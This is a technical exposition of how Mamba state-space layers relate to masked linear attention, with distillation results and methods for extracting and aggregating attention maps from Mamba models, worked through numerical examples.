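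Whole-model timings from Lahoti and colleagues (2026) support the caution. They compared Mamba-2 with Llama-3.2-1B, a transformer running on the optimised serving software vLLM. Mamba-2 took about twice as long to read a 512-token prompt and a third longer to read a 16,384-token prompt. When the timing included generation, the two were nearly equal at 512 tokens, and Mamba-2 was 6.6 times faster at 16,384. This advantage comes from generation, where Mamba-2 runs the plain recurrence while the transformer reads a growing cache for every new token.

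## Where the equivalence holds and where it stops

Mamba-2 is exactly equivalent to masked linear attention because each head applies a single decay factor to its whole state. Mamba-1 and several newer recurrent layers do not meet this condition, though some of them still have a different exact attention form. Softmax attention has no exact counterpart among SSMs with a fixed state size, so these SSMs can only approximate it.

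### Mamba-1 needs one mask per state coordinate

In Mamba-1, $A_t$ is a diagonal matrix with $N$ different decay factors. The coordinates of the state never mix, so the layer amounts to $N$ one-coordinate SSMs whose outputs are added. With $a_t^{(n)}$ for the decay of coordinate $n$,

$$M_{ij} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(a_i^{(n)}\cdots a_{j+1}^{(n)}\big)\,C_{i,n}B_{j,n}.$$

A diagonal SSM can be written as a sum of terms, each of which is masked attention with one-dimensional queries and keys and its own decay mask. Dao and Gu had suggested that the duality extends to diagonal SSMs, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues worked out the details in *On Structured State-Space Duality* (2025).

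In the three-token example from the previous section, the decays were 0.5 at step 2 and 0.8 at step 3. Suppose the second coordinate now has a decay of only 0.1 at step 3, with everything else unchanged. The two coordinates contribute

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & & \\ 0.5 & 0 & \\ 0.4 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & & \\ 0 & 1 & \\ 0 & 0.2 & 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & & \\ 0.5 & 1 & \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

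The second token's weight in the last output falls from 1.6 to 0.2, because that token wrote only to the second coordinate. The first token wrote only to the first coordinate and keeps its weight of 0.4.

No single decay mask produces this matrix from the same queries and keys. The key-query scores below the diagonal are 1, 1 and 2, so the mask would need $L_{21} = 0.5$, $L_{31} = 0.4$ and $L_{32} = 0.1$. But in a decay mask $L_{31}$ equals $L_{32}L_{21}$, which is 0.05 here, not 0.4.

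With separate decays, Hu and colleagues count about $4NTd$ operations for $T$ tokens and $d$ channels, the same order as with one shared decay. But their algorithm runs the $N$ recurrences in parallel instead of using the large matrix multiplications that make Mamba-2 fast on GPUs.

### The same matrix from other queries and keys

The words "with the same queries and keys" matter a great deal. If no decay factor is zero, the decays can move out of the mask altogether. Let $P_t^{(n)}$ be the product of all decays of coordinate $n$ up to step $t$. The decay between $j$ and $i$ is then $P_i^{(n)}/P_j^{(n)}$, so multiplying each query coordinate by $P_i^{(n)}$ and dividing each key coordinate by $P_j^{(n)}$ leaves $M$ unchanged. (Hu and colleagues print this formula with the letters for queries and keys swapped.) The modified example has these new vectors:

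| Token | New query | New key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.1) | (2.5, 20) |

The dot product of the last query and the second key is $0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.2$, as required, and the other entries match too. Mamba-1's decay factors are exponentials, so they are always positive. For any given text, a Mamba-1 channel therefore computes plain linear attention with $N$-dimensional queries and keys and no decay.

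This form has little practical use. The third key already contains a 20, and with a decay of 0.9 per token, the keys would grow by a factor of about $10^{45}$ over 1,000 tokens, which is too large for single precision. Each new query and key also depends on every token before it, whereas an attention layer computes each key from the vector at one position.

Folding divides by the decay factors, so it fails when one is exactly zero. Hu and colleagues give a condition that also covers this case. They call a column of $M$ new if its part from the diagonal down is not a linear combination of the columns to its left, restricted to the same rows. An SSM with state size $N$ has a single-mask form with $N$-dimensional queries and keys exactly when all nonzero entries of its matrix lie in blocks along the diagonal and each block has at most $N$ new columns. The gaps between blocks correspond to zeros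 in the mask. Within a block, the limit on new columns lets us fill in the entries above the diagonal so that the whole block has rank at most $N$ and can be written as $QK^\top$.

Their example of a matrix that fails has four tokens, with 2 on the diagonal and 1 just below it:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & & & \\ 1 & 2 & & \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A diagonal SSM with two coordinates can produce this matrix if the coordinates reset to zero at alternate steps. Two-dimensional queries and keys with one mask cannot produce it, because the entries just below the diagonal put all four tokens in one block and the first three columns are new.

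A second counterexample is easier to interpret. Every output equals its own input, except that the last output also adds the first token. A state of size 2 is enough, because one coordinate can keep the first token while each new token overwrites the other. A single decay mask can carry the first token to the last output only if none of its factors is zero. The query-key dot products must then be zero for every other pair of an output and an earlier token, which requires queries and keys with at least $T-1$ dimensions.

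From examples like the four-token matrix, Hu and colleagues conclude that diagonal SSMs are strictly more expressive than SSMs with one shared decay. Both counterexamples rely on decays of exactly zero, which Mamba-1 can approach but never reach. With nonzero decays, the two kinds of SSM produce the same set of matrices for a given $N$. Separate decays benefit Mamba-1 only by changing what it can compute from tokens with its learned projections.

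### Why softmax attention has no state-space dual

Every block on or below the diagonal of an SSM's matrix has rank at most $N$. The exponential in softmax attention can raise the rank of such a block without limit, and Hu and colleagues use this to prove that softmax attention has no dual with a fixed state size.

Six tokens are enough to see the effect. Let queries and keys be single numbers, with keys 1, 2 and 3 for the first three tokens and queries 1, 2 and 3 for the last three. The scores between the two groups are on the left, and on the right are the same scores after exponentiation, with base 2 instead of $e$ to keep the numbers round:

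$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 & 6 \\ 3 & 6 & 9 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 4 & 8 \\ 4 & 16 & 64 \\ 8 & 64 & 512 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Every row of the left matrix is a multiple of the first, so its rank is 1 and linear attention has to carry only one number per channel from the first three tokens to the last three. The right matrix has determinant 3,072 and therefore rank 3. Softmax also divides each row by its sum, but this does not change the rank, so a recurrent layer would have to carry at least three numbers.

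The same construction with $2n$ tokens gives an $n \times n$ block of rank $n$. Each row contains successive powers of a different number, so the block is a Vandermonde matrix up to row scaling and has a nonzero determinant. The required state therefore grows with the length of the text. A state of size $T$ would be enough for a text of $T$ tokens, but it would save nothing compared with a key-value cache.

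The proof rules out only exact equality. A full-rank matrix can be very close to a low-rank one, so the proof does not establish how well an SSM can approximate the attention matrices of a trained transformer.

Rank arguments can also overstate the difference between Mamba-2 and linear attention. In *RNN as Linear Transformer*, a study of Mamba for images, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) use rank to place Mamba between softmax and linear attention. They bound the rank of an off-diagonal block of Mamba-2's matrix by $N$ times the rank of the mask's block, and assume that learning can raise the second factor above 1. But a decay mask is 1-semiseparable, so its blocks below the diagonal have rank at most 1, and Mamba-2's bound is $N$, the same as for linear attention with $N$-dimensional keys. Yang and colleagues also measured how well feature maps separate the foreground of an image from the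 background, and found that softmax attention did best and linear attention worst. That result may well hold, but the rank bound does not explain it.

### Transitions that mix coordinates

All the layers so far have a diagonal $A_t$. DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, instead uses $A_t = I - \beta_t k_tk_t^\top$, which mixes the coordinates of the state. This transition removes some of what the state holds along the current key before the layer writes the new value.

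A layer with mixing can still have an attention form if a change of coordinates undoes the mixing. If one fixed change of coordinates makes every transition diagonal, whatever the input, the layer becomes a sum of masked matrices, as in Mamba-1. Rochau applies a classical theorem of linear algebra to show that such a change exists exactly when every two transitions commute (their order of multiplication does not matter) and each transition is diagonalisable on its own.

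RetNet, gated linear attention and all three generations of Mamba satisfy the condition, though RetNet and Mamba-3 need complex coordinates. DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 satisfy it only with special weights, such as those that make all keys point along one line. RWKV-7 is a recurrent language model whose transitions are a diagonal matrix minus a rank-one matrix.

For DeltaNet, two keys show the problem. Set $\beta = 1$ and take the keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Their transitions are

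$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A' = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Suppose an earlier token leaves the state at $(0,1)$, and a later query $(1,0)$ reads the first coordinate. Applying $A$ and then $A'$ gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$, so the earlier token's weight is $-0.5$. Applying them in the opposite order gives $(0, 0.5)$, so the weight is 0.

Rochau turns this observation into a general test. In masked linear attention, the tokens between a source and a reader affect the source's weight only through products of scalars, which do not depend on the tokens' order. If swapping two of these tokens changes the weight, the layer is neither masked linear attention with any finite number of masks nor a limit of such layers.

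The test assumes that each token's decay, query and key depend on that token alone, by the same rule at every position. Without this assumption, the distinction disappears, since Rochau shows that any SSM with invertible transitions becomes plain linear attention if its queries and keys may depend on the whole text so far. The construction uses the same folding as for Mamba-1, with products of matrices in place of products of decays. It would also cover DeltaNet with unit-length keys, as long as $\beta_t$ is never exactly 1.

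Under the assumption, the equivalence is exact in both directions. SSMs that can be diagonalised in one fixed basis have the same token-to-token weights as unnormalised masked linear attention with one mask per state coordinate. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 meet the assumption only if the tokens are defined as the vectors after the short convolution, because the convolution combines several neighbouring positions before the layer computes its coefficients.

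### Mamba-3's mask and rotations

Mamba-3 stays within the duality but changes both of its factors, the mask and the key-query scores. The two-band matrix in its mask acts as a convolution over the current and previous token, and the two write strengths come from a better approximation of the continuous system. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 evaluate the input only at the end of each step, while Mamba-3 takes a weighted average of both ends, with a weight $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 that it computes from the token. Lahoti and colleagues derive

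$$\gamma_t = \lambda_t\Delta_t, \qquad \beta_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\alpha_t$$

for the current and the previous token, where $\alpha_t$ is the decay factor. Setting $\lambda_t = 1$ gives back Mamba-2. With decays of 0.5 and 0.8, step sizes of 1 and $\lambda_t = 0.5$ throughout, the mask is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & & \\ 0.5 & 1 & \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & & \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & & \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

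This matrix matches Mamba-2's mask below the diagonal, but its diagonal entries are half as large. The block in rows 2 and 3 and columns 1 and 2 has determinant 0.2 and rank 2, whereas the same block of a decay mask has rank 1. In general, token $j$ enters its own output with strength $\lambda_j\Delta_j$ and every later output with strength $\lambda_j\Delta_j + (1-\lambda_{j+1})\Delta_{j+1}$, times the decays after step $j$. The weight of token $j$ in the state therefore also depends on the next token.

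The second change affects the scores. Mamba-3 treats the state as complex-valued. In terms of real numbers, it groups the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair at every step by an angle computed from the token. This allows it to track parity. If a pair starts at $(1,0)$ and turns 180 degrees at each 1 but stays still at each 0, it ends at $(-1,0)$ after an odd number of ones and at $(1,0)$ after an even number.

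Angles in the same plane add up, so the rotations affect the weight $M_{ij}$ only through their total between tokens $j$ and $i$. Rotating each key and query by the total angle up to its own position has the same effect, and the recurrence then needs only a decay. Many transformers encode positions this way with rotary embeddings, whose angles follow a fixed schedule, whereas in Mamba-3 the angles depend on the text. Folding rotations into the keys avoids the numerical problems of folding in decays, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. All coordinate pairs in a head share the same decay, so the head still needs only one mask.

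### How closely SSM matrices fit trained attention

Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, measured how well different kinds of matrices can approximate the attention matrices of a trained transformer. They ran Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 samples of 512 tokens, took the attention matrix of one random head per layer, and fitted matrices from several families to it. The table gives the average Frobenius distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between entries) for samples from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Results on three other datasets were similar.

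| Family of matrices | $N = 16$ | $N = 32$ | $N = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (causal low-rank) | 0.619 | 0.322 | 0.132 |
| RetNet (constant decay) | 0.530 | 0.268 | 0.110 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.522 | 0.262 | 0.107 |
| Mamba-2 with skip term | 0.477 | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| General semiseparable | 0.266 | 0.127 | 0.046 |

The skip term adds a multiple of each token's own input to Mamba's output, which puts a constant on the diagonal of the matrix. Convolutions did far worse than any of these families, at 12.0. The norm of a causal softmax matrix for 512 tokens is at least 2.6, so the best Mamba-2 fit at $N = 64$ is off by less than 4%.

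Bick and colleagues attribute Mamba-2's advantage over linear attention to a more expressive mask, but the folding argument casts doubt on this. Bick and colleagues fitted the queries, keys and decays freely to each matrix, without requiring that a layer compute them from tokens. The first three families in the table therefore contain exactly the same matrices, because any positive decay can be folded into the queries and keys. The gaps between them must come from the fitting, which used 10,000 steps of gradient descent and apparently found good solutions more easily with a decay mask. The comparison with general semiseparable matrices is also uneven, because they used a different algorithm for those, which copies the diagonal exactly.

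Trained layers are a better test, because they have to compute queries and keys from tokens. Bick and colleagues built such layers by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Their teacher was Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, and their method, MOHAWK, has three stages:

1. In each layer, train the student's Mamba-2 matrix to match the teacher's attention matrix in Frobenius distance. All layers train independently, on the inputs that the teacher's layers receive.
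2. Train each Mamba-2 block so that its output matches that of the teacher's attention block.
3. Copy the teacher's remaining weights into the student and train the whole model to reproduce the teacher's predictions.

The three stages used 80 million, 160 million and 2.76 billion tokens. The student, Phi-Mamba, is a modified Mamba-2. It has separate queries and keys for each head, as the teacher does, and omits the step size, the nonlinearity after the convolution and the normalisation before the output projection.

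Phi-Mamba averaged 62.6% on six language tests, compared with 64.9% for its teacher, Phi-1.5, and 59.6% for a Mamba-2 model of similar size trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens. Phi-Mamba itself was trained on only 3 billion tokens, but it benefits from the teacher's training on 150 billion. It also shares the teacher's weaknesses. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, Phi-Mamba scored 50.1% and Phi-1.5 scored 53.4%, while the Mamba-2 model reached 65.7%. A hybrid that kept 4 of the teacher's 24 attention layers came within 1.2 points of the teacher on the five tests other than LAMBADA.

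Matching the matrices directly contributed little to these results. With training fixed at 5 billion tokens, stage 3 alone gave an average of 54.5%, stages 2 and 3 gave 62.3%, and all three gave 62.7%. During stage 2, the student's matrices moved away from the teacher's before coming closer again.

The kind of matrix mattered far more. With the same shorter recipe, a student with Mamba-2 matrices averaged 59.2%, one with linear attention 36.4% and one with convolutions 35.0%. The 23-point gap between Mamba-2 and linear attention seems surprising, given how little the free fits differed. A likely reason is that a trained layer computes each key from one position, or a few neighbouring ones, so it cannot absorb the decays of the whole preceding text into its keys.

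*Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the duality more directly. The method first replaces softmax attention with linear attention, using a small learned network for the function $\phi$ applied to queries and keys. It then copies the result into a Mamba-2 layer with all decay factors set to 1, so the new layer starts out computing the same function as the linear attention, and continues training with the decays free to change. It also puts back the division that makes each row of weights sum to one.

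Moudgil and colleagues distilled the transformer Pythia-1B into a student with no attention layers. After 10 billion tokens of distillation, the student reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the teacher. The student trailed the teacher by more on tasks that depend on recalling details from the context. The first version of the paper contained an error that kept the decays from training properly, and the researchers reran all experiments after fixing it.

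In *2Mamba2Furious*, Mongaras and Larson (2026) simplify the Mamba-2 layer, modify its decay mask and use a higher-order state to bring it closer to softmax attention. They report accuracy close to that of softmax attention, with much less memory use on long texts.

### What "linear" means here

A Mamba layer is linear in the inputs $x_j$ only while its coefficients are held fixed. Because those coefficients depend on the text, the layer is not linear in the text, and the matrix $M$ describes one layer on one text. For example, suppose a layer computes $x_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as linear functions of the token's vector and keeps its decays constant. Doubling every token's vector then doubles all three and multiplies the output by eight. A real Mamba layer is further from linear because its step sizes also change.

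The entries of $M$ are also harder to interpret than softmax weights. Softmax attention computes a weighted average, so each channel of its output lies between the smallest and largest value in that channel. Outputs computed with $M$ can fall outside that range. In the original three-token example, the values were 2, 1 and 3, and the last output was 11.4.

Entries of $M$ can also be negative. If the last query in that example were $(1,-2)$ instead of $(1,2)$, the last row of $M$ would be $0.4, -1.6, -1$ and the output $-3.8$. The layer would subtract multiples of the second and third tokens' values, which a single softmax attention head cannot do with its weights. The entries are also not proportions, so a weight of 0.4 does not mean a 40% share. A weight near zero may be the sum of large contributions from different state coordinates that cancel.

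## Extracting attention maps from Mamba layers

A Mamba-1 model never computes the matrix of token-to-token weights while it runs, so plotting an attention map requires rebuilding the matrix from quantities the model does compute. Ali and colleagues gave the first procedure for doing this, which covers the SSM but not the rest of the Mamba block. Later methods add the other parts of the block. They also differ in how they combine thousands of maps into one picture, and that choice can change which token looks important.

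### From a forward pass to a map

For Mamba-1 the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on a text. In each layer and at each token $t$, record the step size $\Delta_t$ of every channel and the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$, which all channels share. Take the entries $A_n$ of the matrix $A$ from the model's parameters.
2. Pick a channel. For each pair of positions $j \le i$, add up the channel's step sizes from token $j+1$ to token $i$.
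3. Multiply the sum by each $A_n$ and exponentiate. This gives the decay of each state coordinate between the two positions.
4. Combine the decays with the write at $j$ and the read at $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i^\top \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big)\Delta_j B_j = \sum_{n=1}^{N} C_{i,n}\,\exp\Big(A_n\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_k\Big)\,\Delta_j B_{j,n}.$$

5. Repeat for the other channels and layers.

This is the matrix $M$ of the previous sections with the step size written out. Multiplying it by the channel's inputs should reproduce the SSM's output before the gate, apart from the skip term, which makes an implementation easy to check. These inputs are the values after the convolution and its activation, not the token vectors that enter the block.

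Take a channel with two state coordinates, $A = (-1, -2)$, and step sizes of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 at three tokens. Let $B_1 = (1,-1)$ and $C_3 = (1,1)$. The step sizes after token 1 sum to 0.5, so by token 3 the two coordinates of token 1's contribution to the state decay to 0.61 and 0.37 of their initial values. The weight of token 1 in output 3 is $0.5 \cdot 0.61 - 0.5 \cdot 0.37 \approx 0.12$, where the factor 0.5 is the step size at token 1.

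### Query, key and history

Ali and colleagues split the formula into three factors to compare it with ordinary attention. Let $s_k$ be the number from which the layer computes the step size, $\Delta_k = \mathrm{softplus}(s_k) = \ln(1+e^{s_k})$. They replace softplus with the simpler ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. With $A$ in its proper place, the result is

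$$\alpha_{ij} \approx Q_i^\top H_{ij} K_j, \qquad Q_i = C_i, \quad K_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_j)\,B_j, \quad H_{ij} = \exp\Big(A\!\!\sum_{\substack{k=j+1\\ s_k>0}}^{i}\!\! s_k\Big).$$

The query depends on the reading position $i$ and the key on the source position $j$. The diagonal matrix $H_{ij}$ depends on all the tokens after $j$ up to $i$, and softmax attention scores have no such factor. Ali and colleagues suggest that this factor could help Mamba use continuous historical context more efficiently than attention does.

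The paper's formula for $H_{ij}$ has $A$ after the exponential instead of inside it. Taken literally, it would give the first coordinate in the example above a factor of $-e^{0.5} \approx -1.65$ instead of the correct $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, and the factor would grow in magnitude with distance. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) places $A$ correctly, although its formula gives each channel a single decay coefficient where Mamba-1 has $N$.

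The ReLU version is useful for intuition but not for computing maps. A step size of 0.1 corresponds to $s_k \approx -2.25$, which ReLU turns into zero. The token would then add nothing to the state and cause no decay, while in the real layer it adds a little and causes slight decay. The procedure already records the exact step sizes, so they don't need to be approximated.

### How many maps there are

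Each of the $N$ terms in the sum for $\alpha_{ij}$ defines its own matrix, so one Mamba-1 channel adds up $N$ inner matrices. A transformer layer has one matrix per head. Ali and colleagues compare Vision-Mamba-Tiny, an image model with 384 channels per layer, with DeiT-Tiny, a transformer with 3 heads per layer. Vision-Mamba-Tiny has $128N$ times as many matrices per layer, which they round to $100N$. With $N = 16$, it has 6,144 inner matrices per layer, while DeiT-Tiny has 3. Summing the $N$ matrices in each channel still leaves 384 maps per layer.

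These numbers overstate how much the attention maps vary. The channels of a Mamba-1 layer share $B_j$ and $C_i$, so they all use the same products $C_{i,n}B_{j,n}$ for each coordinate $n$. They differ only in their step sizes and their entries of $A$, which determine how much each token adds to the state and how fast each coordinate decays.

In Mamba-2 the overlap is greater still. The channels of a head share one decay factor and one step size, so they also share one map. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, a study of how Mamba models treat boundary tokens, accordingly takes the head as the unit of analysis in Mamba-2 and the channel in Mamba-1. If all heads of a layer use the same $B$ and $C$, the map of head $h$ is

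$$\alpha^{(h)}_{ij} = L^{(h)}_{ij}\,\Delta^{(h)}_j\,(C_i^\top B_j).$$

Here all heads share one score table, $CB^\top$. Larger models may divide the heads into groups. The heads in each group share $B$ and $C$, as described in *GHOST* (2026), a method for removing unneeded state coordinates, so the layer has one score table per group. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) derives the same kind of map for Mamba-2 and uses the query and key projections to choose which video tokens to keep.

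The shared score table also determines the sign of each weight, because decays and step sizes are positive. For any pair of tokens, all heads in a group therefore have weights of the same sign, whereas Mamba-1 channels can have weights of opposite signs. In the two-coordinate example, a channel with $A = (-2,-1)$ and otherwise identical numbers would give token 1 a weight of $-0.12$ instead of $0.12$.

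A complete set of Mamba-1 maps is too large to look through and hard to store. A model with 370 million parameters has 98,304 maps, one for each of the 2,048 channels in each of its 48 layers. For a text of 1,000 tokens, these maps contain about 98 billion numbers, which take up about 390 gigabytes in single precision. A Mamba-2 model of the same width, with 64 channels per head, has 32 maps per layer.

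### Adding the rest of the block

A map of the SSM alone leaves out the block's short convolution and its gate. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via A Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend the map to these parts by writing each one as a matrix. For one channel of Mamba-1 and a text of $T$ tokens, all of the matrices are $T \times T$:

- The convolution becomes a matrix $F$ with the same few filter weights in every row, shifted by one position from each row to the next. It does not depend on the text.
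- The activation after the convolution is SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoids for all positions go on the diagonal of a matrix $Z$.
- The gate multiplies the output at each position by a number, so it becomes a diagonal matrix $G$.

The map for the whole block is the product

$$W = G\,\alpha\,Z\,F.$$

A small example shows what the convolution does. In the three-token example from the earlier sections, the last row of the SSM's matrix was $0.4, 1.6, 3$. Suppose the filter has weight 1 for the current token and 0.5 for the previous one, and leave out the activation and gate. The last row becomes

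$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 & 3 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & & \\ 0.5 & 1 & \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.2 & 3.1 & 3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first token's weight triples because the convolution also puts half of that token into the SSM's input at position 2. The second token now has more weight than the third.

The gate rescales whole rows, so it cannot change the relative weights of the source tokens within one channel. But it can shrink a channel's row almost to zero at one position and enlarge it at another, which changes how much that channel contributes when the channels are combined.

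For Mamba-2, Wolf and colleagues represent the normalisation after the gate as one more diagonal matrix on the left, containing the reciprocal of each head's scale at each position. Their printed formula measures the spread around the mean, but the RMS normalisation they name doesn't subtract a mean, so an implementation should follow the model's code here.

The formulation leaves out the block's first and last linear layers because they mix channels rather than tokens. It also omits biases and the skip term. Including the skip term would add a constant to the diagonal of $\alpha$.

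Wolf and colleagues apply the same steps to other recurrent layers. In Griffin, each channel's state is a single number, so each weight is a product of decays and a write factor. RWKV's weights are exponentials divided by their sum, so they are positive before the gate acts on them. For RWKV, they ignore the shift that blends each token's value with its predecessor's.

In *Differential Mamba*, Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025) used the formulation to design a new architecture. They aimed to reduce the weight on irrelevant tokens by subtracting one map from another, as an earlier transformer variant does. Subtracting one SSM from another worked worse than an ordinary Mamba layer, but subtracting one whole block from another helped slightly, lowering perplexity on WikiText-103 from 20.41 to 20.01 in a 12-layer model. They also had to add a normalisation because SSM outputs have no fixed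 scale.

### What the map holds fixed

$W$ reproduces the output for the text the model ran on, apart from the omitted terms. As with $M$, its entries are weights only while the coefficients stay fixed, and for $W$ these include the sigmoids, the gate and the normalisation factors as well as the step sizes, $B$ and $C$. An entry of $W$ is therefore a share of the output the model produced for that text, and does not predict how the output would change if a token changed.

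The change calculated with the sigmoid fixed and the actual change can even have opposite signs. Suppose the convolution gives $-2$ for some position. Its sigmoid is 0.119, so SiLU returns $-0.238$. With the sigmoid fixed, raising the input to $-1.9$ would raise the result by 0.012. But the sigmoid changes too, and the result falls to $-0.247$.

### One token's total contribution

A map of one channel has a single number for each pair of tokens, but the block's output at each position is a vector. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) regroups the forward pass so that each pair of tokens gets a vector, $T_i(x_j)$, the part of the output at position $i$ that comes from token $j$. These vectors add up to the block's output at position $i$, $y_i = \sum_{j\le i} T_i(x_j)$.

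To compute $T_i(x_j)$, follow token $j$ through the block. The input projection widens its vector, and a convolution of width $w$ then adds it, with different weights, to the SSM's inputs at positions $j$ to $j+w-1$. Let $u_{j,m}$ be token $j$'s part of the activated input at position $j+m$. The SSM carries each of these parts to position $i$ with its usual weights, so token $j$'s part of the SSM output is

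$$v_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_{m=0}^{w-1}\big(M_{i,j+m} + \delta_{i,j+m}D\big)\,u_{j,m}.$$

Here $M_{i,p}$ is a diagonal matrix with one weight per channel (the $\alpha_{ip}$ of that channel), $D$ is the skip term, and $\delta_{i,p}$ is 1 if $i = p$ and 0 otherwise. (The paper's printed sum starts at position $j+1$, which would leave out the token's own position.) Finally, the part passes through the gate $z_i$ and the output projection $W_o$:

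$$T_i(x_j) = W_o^\top\,(z_i \circ v_{i\leftarrow j}).$$

For Mamba-2, Pitorro and Treviso also multiply by the normalisation factor at position $i$, held at its actual value, and drop the offset.

The activation is hard to split by token because at each position it acts on a sum over several tokens, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens contribute 1 each, SiLU of the total is 1.76, but the separate values add up to 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each token's part anyway, because this gave smaller errors than the Taylor approximations they tried. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, the average gap between the real and the reassembled layer output was 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third. They also continued training the model while phasing out the activation. The decomposition then had no error, and the model's translation score fell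 only from 83.4 to 83.3.

Retraining seems unnecessary, though, because Wolf and colleagues' treatment of SiLU would also remove the error. It multiplies every token's part by the sigmoid of the full sum. In the example, each token would get $1 \cdot 0.88$, giving the required total of 1.76. Pitorro and Treviso already handle the normalisation this way. Only the convolution's bias would be left over, because it belongs to no token.

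### From many channels to one number

The simplest way to get one map per layer is to average over channels, as Ali and colleagues do, but weights with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a block has two channels, the gate is 1, the output projection is the identity, and all the values are 1. Token 1 has weights 0.8 and $-0.8$ in the two channels, and token 2 has weights 0.1 and 0.1. The average weight is 0 for token 1 and 0.1 for token 2, even though token 1 contributes the larger vector to the output, $(0.8, -0.8)$ compared with $(0.1, 0.1)$.

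The average also ignores the values, so a large weight on a value of zero still counts. And it ignores the output projection, which may amplify some channels and suppress others.

LaTIM combines the channels into a vector first and computes a score afterwards. One option is the vector's length, which is 1.13 for token 1 and 0.14 for token 2. A second option, ALTI, comes from earlier work on transformers and measures how much closer a token's contribution brings the sum to the full output:

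$$\text{score}_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. In the example, the output is $(0.9, -0.7)$, with a norm of 1.6. Without token 1 the norm would be 0.2, and without token 2 it would still be 1.6. Token 1 therefore gets the whole score. The two options disagree when contributions cancel. Two large and opposite contributions both have great length, but ALTI can give them little or nothing. Neither score records the direction of the contribution.

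Some studies do not combine the channels into a single map. *LongMamba* (2025) examines the scores of Ali and colleagues channel by channel. For Falcon-Mamba-7B, Nguyen and colleagues average the first token's weight over all later positions within each channel and report the share of channels whose average exceeds 0.3. They sample 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer, so a share near one half has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With this measure, weights of opposite sign in different channels cannot cancel, but a channel with a large negative average counts the same as one with an average of zero.

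Plotting the maps also requires a way to handle negative weights, because most colour scales are designed for positive ones. Ali and colleagues take absolute values and rescale them to between 0 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues apply a softmax to the maps for their plots. The two methods can give opposite impressions. With the last query changed to $(1,-2)$, the last row of the three-token example was $0.4, -1.6, -1$. Taking absolute values and dividing by the largest in the matrix gives 0.25, 1 and 0.63, so the second token looks most important. A softmax over the row gives 0.72, 0.10 and 0.18, so the same token looks least important.

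### From many layers to one map

Information can also reach a position indirectly, through an intermediate token in an earlier layer. Attention rollout, a method from transformer research, accounts for this by multiplying the layers' maps. In Ali and colleagues' version, each layer's channel average $\bar\alpha$ gets an added identity matrix, which represents the skip connection around the block:

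$$\rho = (I + \bar\alpha^{(\Lambda)})\cdots(I + \bar\alpha^{(2)})(I + \bar\alpha^{(1)}),$$

with $\Lambda$ layers and the last layer on the left. Expanding the product gives one term for every route through the layers. For image classifiers, they take the row of the classification token, a special position from which the model reads its answer, and display it as a heatmap over the image. Vision Mamba models read the image in both directions, so the maps for the two directions are added first.

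Rollout was designed for positive weights. With signed weights, two routes can cancel. For example, if token 1 reaches position 3 directly with weight 0.5 and through token 2 with weight $0.5 \cdot (-1)$, its total weight is zero. The scale is also arbitrary. Rollout adds the identity to each layer's matrix, so a diagonal weight of 0.1 in every layer compounds to a factor of about 97 over 48 layers.

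Rollout also multiplies averages over channels, which is not the same as averaging the products. Suppose there are two channels, and the first layer passes a token on only in channel 1 while the second layer reads only channel 2. If nothing mixed the channels in between, no information would get through, but each average would be 0.5, so rollout would give 0.25. In a real model, the linear projections between the SSMs do mix channels, but rollout doesn't use them.

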